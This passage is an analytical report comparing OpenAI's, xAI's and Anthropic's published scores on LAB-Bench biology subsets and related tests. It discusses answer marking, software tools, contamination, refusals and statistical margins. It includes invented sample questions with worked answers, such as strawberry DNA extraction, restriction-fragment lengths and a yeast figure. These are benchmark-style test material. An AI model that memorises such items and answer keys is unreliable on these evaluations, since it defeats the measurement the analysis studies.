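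> A class wants to extract DNA from strawberries. The students mash the fruit with salt and washing-up liquid, strain the mash through a coffee filter, and gently pour ice-cold water on top of the juice. White threads of DNA should appear, but none do. How should the class change the procedure?

In the multiple-choice form, a list follows:

- A. Pour ice-cold alcohol on top instead of water.
- B. Use twice as much salt.
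- C. Mash the fruit for five more minutes.
- D. Strain the juice a second time.
- E. Insufficient information.

In the open-ended form, the model is given only the question and writes a short answer. The right answer is still to use alcohol, because DNA dissolves in water but comes out of solution in alcohol.

The example shows why OpenAI considers the open-ended form harder and more realistic. The multiple-choice list narrows the problem to four possible changes. Someone who has forgotten the chemistry might still notice that three of them only do more of what the class has already done, and pick the fourth. Without the list, that person has to consider every step and know that the missing ingredient is alcohol. This is closer to the position of a beginner whose experiment has failed and who has no list of fixes to choose from.

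Random guessing explains only a small part of o1-preview's drop. If each question had four options besides "Insufficient information", correcting for guesses would lower its 81% to about 75%, still far above 42%. The rest of the drop must come from other changes. The model could no longer eliminate options, and its written answers had to be judged right or wrong. It may also have lost the benefit of the 32-answer vote, but OpenAI did not state how many attempts the December scores used.

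The final o1-preview's lead over GPT-4o also shrank, from 24 points on the multiple-choice version to 8 on the open-ended version. OpenAI had updated GPT-4o in the meantime, which may explain some of the change. It is also possible that o1-preview's main advantage had been in reasoning through a list of options.

### Marking a written answer

Software can check multiple-choice answers against a key, but written answers need a judge. OpenAI does not name the judge for ProtocolQA Open-Ended in any of the six cards discussed below, dated December 2024 to September 2026. It does not publish the marking instructions either.

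OpenAI's other tests suggest how it may mark open-ended ProtocolQA answers. According to the December 2024 card, OpenAI used a version of o1-preview to mark long answers about biological threats. It checked the model's marks against a biosecurity expert's, then adjusted the marking guide. For a set of 50 open-ended questions on tacit knowledge, it compared each answer with an ideal one. For ProtocolQA, a model therefore probably compares each answer with the correct option from the multiple-choice version, but this is a guess.

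The marking rules can affect a model's score as much as its ability does. Suppose a model answers 108 questions like the strawberry one as follows. The numbers are invented.

| Kind of answer | Example | Answers | Strict marker | Lenient marker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The right fix | "Use ice-cold alcohol instead of water." | 45 | Right | Right |
| The mistake without a fix | "The water is the problem." | 25 | Wrong | Right |
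| The right fix among needless ones | "Use alcohol, add salt and mash for longer." | 20 | Wrong | Right |
| A wrong fix | "Use riper strawberries." | 18 | Wrong | Wrong |
| **Score** | | **108** | **42%** | **83%** |

Both markers are being reasonable. A strict marker might argue that someone given a list of three changes still doesn't know which one matters, and a lenient marker might reply that the person would try all three and get the DNA.

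Another problem is that FutureHouse wrote the questions so that the correct option only had to be the best one on its list. Without the list, other fixes may be just as good. A biologist might tell the class to run the juice through a commercial DNA purification kit, which could work well but would not match the answer "alcohol" in the key.

### OpenAI's open-ended scores

The table shows OpenAI's results since the company rewrote the questions. The last column gives scores on TroubleshootingBench, the newer test that OpenAI built from scientists' own protocols.

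| Card | Model | ProtocolQA Open-Ended | TroubleshootingBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | o1 and o1-preview | Below 42% | Not used |
| February 2025 | Deep research, with browsing | 28% | Not used |
| February 2025 | Deep research, without browsing | 27% | Not used |
| June 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 37.3% | 44.1% |
| June 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro | 36.7% | 49.6% |
| June 2026 | GPT-Rosalind-5.5 | 36.4% | 53.3% |
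| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 43.5% | 48.0% |
| August 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol, updated | 44.1% | Above 36.4% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 41.4% | 48.4% |

Deep research had the highest scores of the models compared in its card, so 28% was a good result in February 2025. OpenAI took another year and a half to reach 44%, and its next model scored slightly lower. Progress was faster on BioLP-Bench, the public test with a similar format, where o1-preview scored 36% in December 2024. By February, OpenAI found that o3-mini and all later models had passed the published expert average of 38.4%.

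There is little sign in 2026 of a change in metric, which could make a series look flat. The question count and task description stay the same, and the more precise scores are consistent with a single method. OpenAI's scores of 44.14% for the updated GPT-5.6 Sol, 41.36% for GPT-6 Astra and 36.73% for GPT-5.5 Pro correspond to 143, 134 and 119 right answers out of 324. Since 324 is three times 108, OpenAI probably ran the questions three times and averaged the results. It says in the August card that it did this for a cybersecurity test.

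There may have been an earlier change. OpenAI reported the consensus score of its human experts as 57% in December 2024 and 54% in February 2025, with the same number of experts and the same description of the test. OpenAI may have marked the answers again or calculated the consensus differently, or one of the numbers may be a mistake. A three-point change would not explain much, but it is a reason not to compare the o1 models too closely with later ones.

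The fall from 44.1% to 41.4% does not show that GPT-6 Astra is worse at troubleshooting than the model before it. The difference is nine answers out of 324, or three questions per run, and the margin of error on a score of 44% is about 9 points. Repeating the same 108 questions does not remove that error. In February 2025 OpenAI warned that its confidence intervals could be too narrow because they covered variation between attempts but not between questions.

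Refusals could also explain the fall. OpenAI found that Astra refused noticeably more often than earlier models on some of these tests, so it also calculated an upper bound by counting every refusal as a right answer, which raised Astra's score to 45.4%. The adjustment added 4 points on ProtocolQA, compared with 15 on TroubleshootingBench and 27 on a multiple-choice test of tacit knowledge about biological threats. The smaller increase on ProtocolQA makes sense, because it uses ordinary published protocols that give a model less reason to refuse.

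But refusals cannot explain why the scores are so low. OpenAI trained GPT-Rosalind-5.5, its life-science model, not to refuse sophisticated biology questions, and the model still scored only 36.4%.

Rosalind's result is also odd because OpenAI had given it extra training in the life sciences. It beat GPT-5.5 by 63.2% to 55.8% on Labwork Bench, which uses real laboratory protocols, but scored 0.9 points lower than GPT-5.5 on ProtocolQA Open-Ended, a difference of about three answers in 324. OpenAI wrote that Rosalind matched or beat GPT-5.5 on every risk test except virology, but its score here was slightly lower. GPT-5.5 Pro uses roughly ten times as much computing as Rosalind to answer, and it gained nothing on ProtocolQA either. If neither more biology training nor more computing helps, the missing points may have less to do with biology than with how the answers are worded and marked.

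Contamination is a smaller worry here than with most public tests. Deep research scored only one point higher with browsing than without, and OpenAI concluded that contamination had little effect. The comparison only covers answers looked up during the test, so a model could still have seen them in training. But a model that had memorised most of the answers should score well above 44%, unless the marking was very strict.

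### TroubleshootingBench

OpenAI built TroubleshootingBench to test hands-on knowledge, using protocols that are not available online. The question writers had PhDs in virology, genetics, microbiology or protein engineering, and they asked about subtle or realistic mistakes, such as failing to break up a sample properly. After independent experts reviewed the set, it contained 156 questions, all with short written answers. The writers knew from the start that there would be no answer options, so the test avoids the problem of questions converted from multiple choice.

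Every OpenAI model with a published score on both tests scored higher on TroubleshootingBench than on ProtocolQA, and Rosalind scored 17 points higher. This is unexpected because TroubleshootingBench has subtler mistakes and unfamiliar protocols, and OpenAI's experts scored lower on it than a different group of experts had scored on ProtocolQA. Rosalind also beat GPT-5.5 by 9 points on TroubleshootingBench, an improvement that did not show up on ProtocolQA.

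The most likely explanation is that the answer keys for some ProtocolQA questions are too narrow for written answers. But this cannot be the full explanation. The 80th-percentile expert scored 54% on the same questions, so if OpenAI marked the experts and the models in the same way, it was possible to score at least 10 points higher than the best OpenAI model.

In July, OpenAI noted that GPT-5.6 Sol's score of 48.0% on TroubleshootingBench was lower than GPT-5.5's, and suggested that the test might be saturated and the difference might be noise. However, the June card lists GPT-5.5 at 44.1%, which is below Sol's score. OpenAI may have meant GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored 49.6%, or a later run of GPT-5.5. By September, OpenAI was considering retiring the test.

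OpenAI calls the test saturated at a score of 48%, which is strange because the word usually means that models get nearly everything right. OpenAI may mean that the remaining questions are too ambiguous to separate good models from better ones, but it does not explain. Counting refusals as right answers raises GPT-6 Astra's score to 63.5%, so the model may be able to answer more questions than its ordinary score indicates.

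If TroubleshootingBench can be saturated at 48%, ProtocolQA Open-Ended could be saturated at 44%. OpenAI does not raise this possibility. It matters more for ProtocolQA Open-Ended because, in the September card, that was the only one of the four troubleshooting and tacit-knowledge tests on which the model scored below OpenAI's threshold.

### xAI's scores under the same name

xAI also reports a test called ProtocolQA Open-Ended, and its scores are far higher. In xAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026), Grok 4.5 has 87.0%. In xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026), Grok 4.6 has 79.6%. The gap between Grok 4.5 and GPT-5.5 is almost 50 points. GPT-5.6 Sol came out in the same month as Grok 4.5 and scored exactly half as much.

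The two companies probably started from the same questions. xAI cites the LAB-Bench paper as its source, and both of its scores match a whole number of right answers out of 108, the size of the public set (94 for Grok 4.5 and 86 for Grok 4.6). Only about one in ten percentages with one decimal place match a whole number out of 108, so it is unlikely that both scores do by chance. A set of 54 questions would fit equally well, but xAI had no obvious reason to use half of the public set.

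xAI's open-ended version does not seem to be harder than the multiple-choice one. Grok 4.20 scored 79% with the options, and its successor Grok 4.5 scored 87.0% without them. Grok 4.5 is a newer model, so some improvement is to be expected. But o1-preview lost at least 39 points when OpenAI removed the options, and a new model would have to be enormously better to make up for a loss of that size and gain 8 points on top. It is more likely that xAI's version costs a model much less.

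The drop from Grok 4.5 to Grok 4.6 is harder to interpret. It amounts to eight questions, which is within the margin of error for the difference between two such scores. xAI does not comment on it.

### What could explain the gap

Grok 4.5 may simply be better at troubleshooting. Virology results give a rough check, because both companies use troubleshooting questions from SecureBio. Grok 4.5 scored 65.5% on the Virology Capabilities Test. OpenAI reported 55.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol on its set of SecureBio questions, and SecureBio's own best result for the model on the Virology Capabilities Test was 53.5%. The companies may not have run the questions in the same way, but Grok 4.5's lead of 10 to 12 points is much smaller than the 44-point gap. Ability could explain part of that gap, but probably not most of it.

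Safeguards explain very little of the difference between xAI's and OpenAI's scores. xAI ran its biology tests without safeguards, while most OpenAI models can refuse to answer. But counting all of GPT-6 Astra's refusals as correct answers adds only 4 points to its score, and Rosalind, which was trained not to refuse such questions, still scored only 36.4%.

The companies also describe the task differently. OpenAI asks the model how to fix the procedure, while xAI asks it to identify "the single most important mistake". For the strawberry experiment, "they used water in the last step" would fully answer xAI's question but only half answer OpenAI's. xAI's wording also confirms that there is one main mistake and discourages the model from listing several. But anyone who finds a planted mistake can usually see how to undo it. The wording probably helps Grok, but it seems very unlikely to double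 the score by itself.

The developers may also differ in how they count attempts. OpenAI seems to average three runs, so a question that the model gets right in one of three runs adds a third of a point. xAI does not state its method. Its whole-number scores are consistent with a single attempt at each question, but also with counting a question as solved if any of several attempts succeeds, which could raise a score a great deal.

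Grok 4.5 might also have had access to the answers. FutureHouse published the questions in July 2024, and xAI trained the model on public data up to January 2026. xAI does not describe checking for contamination in its biology tests. It says it ran BixBench, a computational biology test, with analysis tools, but does not say whether the model had tools or web search for ProtocolQA. OpenAI's browsing comparison offers limited reassurance because it tested a different model, in early 2025.

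Differences in marking are the most plausible main cause. In the invented example above, one set of answers scored 42% with a strict marker and 83% with a lenient one, a difference nearly as large as the gap between GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.5. If xAI's marker accepts any answer that points towards the correct one, that would also explain why Grok did not seem to do worse without the multiple-choice options. This is an inference from the pattern of scores, since neither company names its marker or publishes its marking instructions.

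The information in the cards rules out refusals as the main cause of the gap and makes it unlikely that the companies used different sets of questions. It isn't enough to separate the effects of marking, repeated attempts, wording and contamination. The companies could settle the question of marking fairly easily if each marked a sample of the other's answers. If GPT-5.6 Sol's answers scored around 80% with xAI's marker, most of the gap would be due to marking rather than to the models.

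## DNA sequence and cloning questions, with and without software

Many SeqQA and CloningScenarios questions have one exact answer, such as the length of a piece of DNA, so marking is less of a problem than for ProtocolQA. The tests differ mainly in whether the people or models taking them could use software. A biologist would normally answer these questions with a DNA program, and FutureHouse's human testers had access to such tools. Anthropic gave its Claude 4 models no such tools, while OpenAI and xAI do not make clear which tools their models had.

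### What the questions ask

SeqQA questions ask for things like the length of the DNA that a pair of primers would copy, or the pieces left after an enzyme cuts a sequence. Here is an invented question of the second kind. The enzyme EcoRI cuts DNA wherever the letters GAATTC appear. A plasmid (a small circle of DNA) is 3,000 letters long, and EcoRI cuts it after letters 400 and 1,300. How long are the pieces?

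One piece lies between the two cuts and has 1,300 − 400 = 900 letters. The other runs from the second cut round the circle to the first and has the remaining 2,100. A tempting wrong answer is 400, 900 and 1,700, which would be right if the DNA were a straight line.

A typical question gives the DNA sequence but not the positions of the cuts. The arithmetic is easy once those are known, but finding them by hand means locating every GAATTC in 3,000 letters, including one that might begin at the end of the printed sequence and finish at its start. Skipping a single letter shifts every later position. A DNA program does the search instantly and without mistakes. Laurent and colleagues describe the same difficulty for language models. The operation may be simple, but the answer depends on handling every letter exactly, which is why biologists built special tools.

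A CloningScenarios question combines several such steps. Suppose the biologist replaces the 900-letter piece with a 720-letter gene that makes cells glow green. The new plasmid should have 2,100 + 720 = 2,820 letters. But the two ends of the gene are alike, so it may have gone in backwards. To find out, the biologist uses a second enzyme that cuts the new plasmid once inside the gene, 120 letters from the gene's start, and once 500 letters beyond the inserted gene. Which piece lengths would show that the gene is the right way round?

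If the gene is the right way round, 600 of its letters and the 500 letters beyond it lie between the two cuts, so the pieces are 1,100 and 1,720 letters long. If the gene is backwards, only 120 of its letters lie between the cuts, plus the same 500, so the pieces are 620 and 2,200 letters long.

Software can simulate every cut and join in this example, but it helps less if the user hasn't realised that the gene might be inserted backwards.

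### Cloning scores from OpenAI and xAI

OpenAI and xAI both published percentages for the 33 public CloningScenarios questions. OpenAI reported consensus@32, and xAI reported accuracy.

| Developer | Model | Score | Right answers out of 33 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o | 39.4% | 13 |
| OpenAI | o1-mini, before safety training | 39.4% | 13 |
| OpenAI | o1-mini, after safety training | 39.4% | 13 |
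| OpenAI | o1-preview, before safety training | 39.4% | 13 |
| OpenAI | o1-preview, nearly final version | 36.4% | 12 |
| xAI | Grok 4 | 45% | 15 |
| xAI | Grok 4.1 | 46% | About 15 |
| xAI | Grok 4.20 | 67% | 22 |

Only Grok 4.20 beat FutureHouse's human testers, who scored 60%. For Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.6, xAI published cloning results only as part of its pooled score.

Grok 4.1's score does not match a whole number of right answers out of 33, because 15 would round to 45% and 16 to 48%. xAI probably ran the questions at least three times and averaged the results, although it does not say so.

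Grok 4.20 scored 21 points higher than Grok 4.1, a difference of about seven questions. The margin of error for that difference would be about 23 points if the models had answered separate sets of questions. They answered the same questions, so the margin is probably smaller, and some of the improvement is likely to be real.

xAI seems to have overlooked it. According to the text of the Grok 4.20 card, the model does worse than people on CloningScenarios, but the card's own table has it seven points ahead. Nearly the same sentence appears in the Grok 4.1 card, where it was correct, so xAI probably copied it without checking it against the new score.

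### The repeated 39.4%

Righetti noticed that four of OpenAI's five cloning results were identical. This seemed somewhat unlikely to happen by chance, and Righetti wondered whether something was wrong with OpenAI's measurement.

Righetti acknowledged that the test was small, but gave its size as 41 questions, which is the full set including the hidden ones. OpenAI used 33. The smaller number makes a tie a little more likely, because a 33-question test has only 34 possible scores and models of similar ability will get just a few of them.

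The small size alone is not enough to explain the result. If each of the five versions had a 39% chance of getting any question right, independently of the others, each would get exactly 13 right about 14% of the time. The chance that at least four of the five would get the same score is below 1%.

But the results were not independent. The five versions came from three models, all made by the same company, and they answered the same questions. A question that is easy for one version is likely to be easy for the rest. If every version got the same 11 questions right and the same 18 wrong, and had an even chance on each of the remaining four, the chance of at least four versions getting the same score would be about 10%. The vote over 32 answers makes this kind of agreement more likely because it removes much of the luck from each question.

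The fifth score is also mild evidence against a fault. Broken software that gave every model the same result should have given the nearly final o1-preview 39.4% too. A subtler fault, such as mistakes in the answer key, could have lowered all five scores without making them identical. OpenAI could clear this up by publishing which questions each version got right.

The tie is therefore weak evidence of an error, and also weak evidence that the new models were no better at cloning than GPT-4o. Each score has a margin of about 17 points, so o1-preview could have been noticeably better and still tied.

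### What happened when models had software

Righetti also suggested that o1-preview might have done better with DNA software. In November 2024, the US and UK governments' AI safety institutes published a joint report with some evidence on this (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). It mainly covers an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with o1-preview and two other models for comparison. The US institute ran the LAB-Bench tests.

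Because the human testers had used external tools for SeqQA and CloningScenarios, the institute gave the models tools for those two subsets. Each model could write and run Python code, with packages for handling sequences, simulating cloning and designing primers. After each command, the model received the output and could try something else before submitting an answer. Staff read the logs of trial runs and adjusted the set-up when they found common errors.

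The institute then repeated the test without Python. In both versions, the models had to choose an answer other than "Insufficient information". This makes Python's effect easier to isolate, because a tool can otherwise raise accuracy just by making a model answer more often, as a literature search tool did for GPT-5.4 on SeqQA.

US AISI and UK AISI found that, without software, the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored significantly below the human testers on SeqQA. With software, it scored slightly above them. Software also significantly improved o1-preview's SeqQA score. On CloningScenarios, software had "no clear effect", and Claude remained well below the human testers.

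In December, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) published a similar report on OpenAI's o1, whose tests added a software package for simulating DNA assembly. Software raised the SeqQA scores of o1 and all the comparison models, and o1 nearly matched the human testers. Software raised o1's cloning score only marginally, but when the institute took the most common of 20 answers to each cloning question, o1 with software matched the human testers. The institute did not try this on SeqQA because 20 attempts at 600 questions would have cost too much.

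These results may understate what o1 could do. The institutes tested an early version that had trouble using tools and formatting its output, and they had to add ways for it to recover from errors. This could be why o1 did not score higher than the human testers on SeqQA, although the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet had.

### Why software helped less with cloning

Part of the reason may be that CloningScenarios has too few questions to show an improvement. If software raised a model's score by 9 points on both subsets, the gain would be obvious on SeqQA, where the margin of error for the difference between two scores is about 5 points. On CloningScenarios, 9 points is three questions, and the margin is about 24 points. The US institute's results are consistent with either no benefit or a fairly large one.

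Models from 2024 may also have lacked the knowledge to use the software well. In the green gene example, a model has to consider that the gene might be backwards before it can simulate that case.

Newer models seem to benefit more from software. Laurent and colleagues tested several on the successors to both subsets, with and without web search and code execution. The tools substantially raised scores on both and reduced the differences between models so much that the paper calls them a "great equalizer". The new cloning tasks are harder because the model has to design a whole procedure, which a program then checks by simulation. There are only 14 of these tasks, so the size of the gain on them is very uncertain.

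Two of the models, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, appeared to do better on these cloning tasks when they received the DNA as a file instead of in the question. The sequences are often 3,000 letters or longer. The model's code can read a file directly, but when the sequence is in the question, the model has to copy it into the code first and may make a mistake.

### Exact answers and answer options

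Even when models have software, multiple-choice options can hide small mistakes. US AISI and UK AISI also report an experiment in which US AISI removed the options from five types of SeqQA question, with 40 questions of each type. It chose types with a single correct answer so that a computer could still mark the answers. The models had Python both with and without the options.

Scores were generally lower without the answer options. The exception was a task that asked how many pieces an enzyme would cut DNA into, where o1 and several other models did about equally well in both formats. The institute suggests that options help less there because a model either finds the cutting sites or does not.

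Many of o1's wrong answers were off by one. For one set of fragments, it answered 50, 876 and 74 letters, but the answer key had 49, 876 and 75. Both sets add up to 1,000, so if the DNA was linear, o1 had found both cutting sites but placed each cut one letter too late. In the multiple-choice version, o1 would probably have picked the right option because it was the closest to its own answer.

Whether such an error matters depends on the task. A biologist checking whether an enzyme has cut a plasmid usually compares the rough sizes of the pieces and would not notice a difference of one letter. But cells read genes three letters at a time, so one extra letter at a join can make the cell misread the rest of the gene. The open-ended version better tests whether a model can do exact work, but it gives no credit for an answer that would have been good enough in practice.

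### Claude's results without software

In 2025, Anthropic ran LAB-Bench on its Claude 4 models without search or bioinformatics tools. Claude Opus 4 still reached or exceeded the human score on SeqQA and CloningScenarios, and Claude Sonnet 4 came close. Anthropic's written account compares the models with people but does not give percentages.

Anthropic again left out bioinformatics tools when it tested a later model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and it put ten example questions in the prompt. According to the *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, the model reached or exceeded the human score on three of the four subsets. The exception was almost certainly FigQA, where Claude Opus 4 had scored far below the human score. Claude Sonnet 4.5 performed much like Claude Opus 4.1 overall but slightly worse on cloning, a difference that means little on 33 questions. Laurent and colleagues cite Anthropic's card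 for its next large model, Claude Opus 4.5, as evidence that models have passed the human level on cloning.

In November 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet needed Python to match the human testers on SeqQA, but six months later Claude Opus 4 matched them without it. The simplest explanation is that Opus 4 was much better at working through long sequences in its written reasoning.

Contamination could also have contributed. Anthropic trained the Claude 4 models on public web data from as late as March 2025, eight months after FutureHouse published the questions, so the models may have learned the answers and not needed software. Anthropic does not describe a check for this in its account of the LAB-Bench results, although it did find that some models used existing knowledge to score highly on a different set of computational biology tasks.

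If the scores are genuine, they probably understate what someone could do with Claude. US AISI and UK AISI argue that when software significantly improves a score, the result with software is the better guide to real benefits and risks, because users often have similar tools. Anthropic could have tested Claude with software on these questions, since it supplied bioinformatics tools for the computational biology tasks in the same card.

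The missing software also affects other people's use of these results. Ho and Berg include SeqQA and CloningScenarios in a chart comparing models with human experts, using model scores from the Claude 4 card and human scores from FutureHouse. For those points, the models had no software but the people did.

### Which results came with software

The table brings together the software each tester allowed and how the models compared with FutureHouse's human testers.

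| Tester | Model | Software | SeqQA | CloningScenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o, o1-mini and o1-preview | Not stated | Not reported | Below |
| US AISI | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, upgraded | Python and biology packages | Slightly above | Well below |
| US AISI | o1 | Python and biology packages | Close, but below | Below, or about equal with a vote over 20 answers |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4 | None | Equal or above | Equal or above |
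| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4 | None | Close | Close |
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | No bioinformatics tools | Equal or above | Equal or above |
| xAI | Grok 4 and Grok 4.1 | Not stated | Not reported | Below |
| xAI | Grok 4.20 | Unclear | Not reported | Above |

It is unclear whether Grok 4.20 could use software on these questions. xAI writes in the model's card that it evaluated the model in single-agent and multi-agent settings, "both of which have access to our internal tools", but does not name the tools or mention them in its account of the biology tests. If they included a way to run code, software might explain some of the 21-point rise from Grok 4.1, and the 67% score would be more comparable to the US institute's results with Python than to Anthropic's without it.

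## Questions on reading figures and tables

When FutureHouse published LAB-Bench in 2024, most models did little better than random guessing on FigQA. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview scored 89.0% with image tools, compared with 77% for FutureHouse's human testers. Most of this improvement probably came from reading images better rather than knowing more biology. TableQA could help check this because it requires similar reasoning with much simpler images, but none of the developers reports it as evidence of risk.

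### What the two subsets ask

TableQA gives the model tables as images, as FigQA does with figures. A FigQA question usually requires the model to combine several details, as in the bean plant example.

Suppose a figure compares three strains of baker's yeast. The left panel has a coloured line for each strain, showing how high the dough rose over four hours. The right panel has a bar for each strain, showing how much sugar was left at the end. The question is how much sugar was left at the end in the dough that was highest after one hour.

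The model has to find the one-hour mark, see which line is highest there, use the legend to match the line's colour to a strain, find that strain's bar in the other panel, and read its height off the axis. In a TableQA question, the same data might look like this:

| Strain | Height after 1 hour | Height after 4 hours | Sugar remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 cm | 9 cm | 3 g |
| B | 6 cm | 8 cm | 5 g |
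| C | 3 cm | 10 cm | 2 g |

The answer is 5 g. With the table, the model only has to find the largest number in one column and read across. With the figure, it has to match colours and estimate heights, and it could easily look at the wrong end of the lines, pick strain C and answer 2 g.

Mistakes also add up over the steps. If a model gets each of the five steps right 90% of the time, and any mistake spoils the answer, it answers 59% of such questions correctly. At 97% per step, it answers 86% correctly. A modest improvement in reading images can therefore raise a FigQA score a lot.

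Neither version of the question requires knowledge of yeast. Real FigQA questions can be subtler, but Laurent and colleagues write that the original figure and table questions measured only whether a model could read the image and choose the best option.

### Anthropic's scores with and without image tools

Anthropic first reported FigQA as evidence of risk. In 2025, Claude Opus 4 scored far below the human testers, probably without image tools.

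Anthropic's later percentages are in the capability sections of its cards, under "Multimodal", the heading for tests that involve images. The table shows results from two cards. Each score is the average of five runs at the highest thinking setting.

| Card | Model | Without tools | With tools | Image tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 56.6% | 69.4% | Cropping |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 58.0% | 78.3% | Cropping |
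| Claude Mythos Preview | Claude Opus 4.6, retested | 58.5% | 75.1% | Cropping and Python |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 59.3% | 76.7% | Cropping and Python |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Claude Mythos Preview | 79.7% | 89.0% | Cropping and Python |

A cropping tool lets the model select part of an image and view that part separately. This helps because figures in biology papers often have many small panels, and models process images at limited resolution. A label that is blurred in the full figure may be readable in a crop.

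With Python, the model can measure a chart in pixels. If the chart's axis has 0 cm at pixel row 400 and 20 cm at row 100, each centimetre is 15 pixels high. A bar whose top is at row 175 therefore stands for (400 − 175) ÷ 15 = 15 cm. The model can also check whether a bar's colour matches an entry in the legend.

Cropping images raised Opus 4.6's score by 20 points. Cropping gives a model no new knowledge of biology, so the model must have been able to answer at least that share of the questions once it could see the details.

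Opus 4.6's lead over human experts is less certain than it first seemed. In the model's card, Anthropic noted that it scored 78.3%, above the experts' 77%. On the 181 public questions, that is a lead of about two questions. In the later retest, the model scored 75.1%, slightly below the experts.

The lower score is surprising because the model had more tools in the retest, and Anthropic had replaced the old grader, whose formatting failures lowered scores. Chance may explain some of the drop, or Opus 4.6 may have used Python where a simple crop would have worked better. The technology site allthings.how lists a third score for the same model, 74.0%, next to 78.6% for Claude Opus 4.7. The 74.0% is probably also a score with tools, since it is so close to the retest result.

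The retest is the better basis for measuring progress because both models had the same set-up. The gain was 13.9 points with tools and 21.2 points without. Comparing the original 78.3% with Mythos Preview's 89.0% gives a gain of 10.7 points, but those two scores came from tests with different tools and graders.

Mythos Preview's lead over the human testers is much clearer than Opus 4.6's was. With tools, it scored 89.0% on 181 questions, with a margin of error of about 5 points, so the whole interval is above the human score of 77%. Without tools, it scored 79.7%, which is too close to the human score to tell whether the model or the testers did better.

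Some of the improvement could come from contamination, since FigQA's figures come from biology papers, many of which are online. Anthropic checked other image tests in the same card for this problem. It left out MMMU-Pro after finding a large fraction of the test's images in its training data. For CharXiv Reasoning, a test on charts from scientific preprints, it rewrote 100 questions so that the correct answers changed. Mythos Preview scored higher on the rewritten questions than on the originals, so it had probably not relied much on memorised answers. Anthropic does not mention such a check for FigQA, though one would be fairly easy to make because a single figure can support many different questions.

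### What replaced FigQA

Anthropic's June 2026 card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 included FigQA among its multimodal tests. FigQA is missing from the contents lists of the Claude Sonnet 5 card three weeks later, the July card for Claude Opus 5, and the September card for Claude Fable 5.1. Scores were near 90%, which may have left too little room to measure progress.

The two most recent of these cards use a harder test of chart reading called Chartography, which has 100 tasks on specialised charts, such as contour maps and the survival curves common in medical papers. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.1 scored 42.6% without tools and 86.2% with them, so even in September 2026, image tools could double a leading model's score on difficult charts. Models are getting better at reading charts without tools, though. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists Chartography scores without tools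 for five models, and the best is 73.4%.

The biology section of the Sonnet 5 card has no LAB-Bench subset, but Anthropic still tests how well the model answers virology questions with images, using the Virology Capabilities Test. A low score on that test could have the same two causes as a low score on FigQA.

### Weak biology or weak vision

xAI lists FigQA under biology, in the part of its cards on dangerous capabilities. Its scores rose slowly and then very fast.

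| Model | FigQA accuracy |
|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 29% |
| Grok 4.1 | 34% |
| Grok 4.20 | 66% |

Grok 4 scored 29%. Guessing among four options would give 25%, so the score is too close to chance to show that Grok 4 could read the figures at all. Grok 4.1 scored five points higher, which is also within the margin of error. The rise from Grok 4.1 to Grok 4.20 is far too large to be chance, and xAI attributes the improvement since Grok 4 to "the multimodal training".

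xAI's other results support this explanation. Grok 4 scored 87% on the biology part of the hazardous-knowledge test WMDP, where the human baseline was 61%. It would be strange for a model with that much knowledge to do no better than guess on FigQA because its biology was weak. Grok 4.20 then scored 91% on WMDP and 79% on ProtocolQA, only a few points more than Grok 4 on each, while its FigQA score more than doubled.

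Grok 4.20 also gained 22 points over Grok 4 on CloningScenarios, which is a text test, so it had improved at more than reading images. Better reasoning may have helped it combine what it saw in a figure. It might also have had a tool for cropping the figures, which raised Opus 4.6's score by 20 points, but xAI does not state whether it did.

Anthropic's results suggest the same conclusion as xAI's. The Mythos Preview card includes ScreenSpot-Pro, which tests whether a model can find particular buttons and menus in screenshots of professional software. This test has nothing to do with biology papers, but its pattern of scores is very similar to FigQA's.

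| Test | Opus 4.6, no tools | Opus 4.6, with tools | Mythos Preview, no tools | Mythos Preview, with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FigQA | 58.5% | 75.1% | 79.7% | 89.0% |
| ScreenSpot-Pro | 57.7% | 83.1% | 79.5% | 92.8% |

The similar scores are partly a coincidence, since the tests differ in difficulty. But on both tests, tools helped Opus 4.6 more than Mythos Preview, and Mythos Preview scored over 20 points higher than Opus 4.6 without them. We would expect this if the ability to see small details limited scores on both tests, but it doesn't prove it, because Mythos Preview was better than Opus 4.6 at most things.

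A low FigQA score is therefore poor evidence that a model knows too little biology to be dangerous. Grok 4 could hardly read a figure, but a user could have typed out the numbers and asked what they meant. FigQA was also the only biology test in the Grok 4.1 card that depended on images, so poor vision could lower its score without affecting the other results. xAI used only text questions from WMDP and the Virology Capabilities Test, and its other biology tests were about written protocols and cloning problems.

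A high FigQA score shows that a model can get information out of a figure, which is useful for anyone working from published research. It does not show that the model could judge whether the experiment was sound or work out what to do next. xAI lists "understanding scientific papers" among the abilities its biology tests cover, but FigQA tests only a small part of that ability.

### What TableQA would add

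Using TableQA alongside FigQA could separate the two causes of a low score better than FigQA can alone. A model that did well on tables but badly on figures would probably have trouble reading graphics, while one that did badly on both might be failing to understand the question or combine information. A TableQA score for Grok 4 could have made xAI's explanation much easier to test.

TableQA was already fairly easy for the best model of 2024, so it is a poor test of progress among the strongest models. It is still useful as a check, because a score of 95% on tables and 29% on figures would be very informative.

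Anthropic's September results in the Fable 5.1 card also cover GDP.pdf, a test on professional documents that include dosage tables and financial filings. Tools doubled Fable 5.1's score on the charts in Chartography but barely changed its score on GDP.pdf, which was 85.4% without tools and 85.1% with them. This is only indirect evidence, because GDP.pdf tests much more than reading tables, but it fits the idea that models read printed numbers much more easily than lines and bars.

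TableQA also has more questions than FigQA, so its scores have slightly smaller margins of error. Without TableQA, an evaluation of how well a model reads papers is incomplete, because researchers often put exact measurements in tables.

### Finding the source as well as reading it

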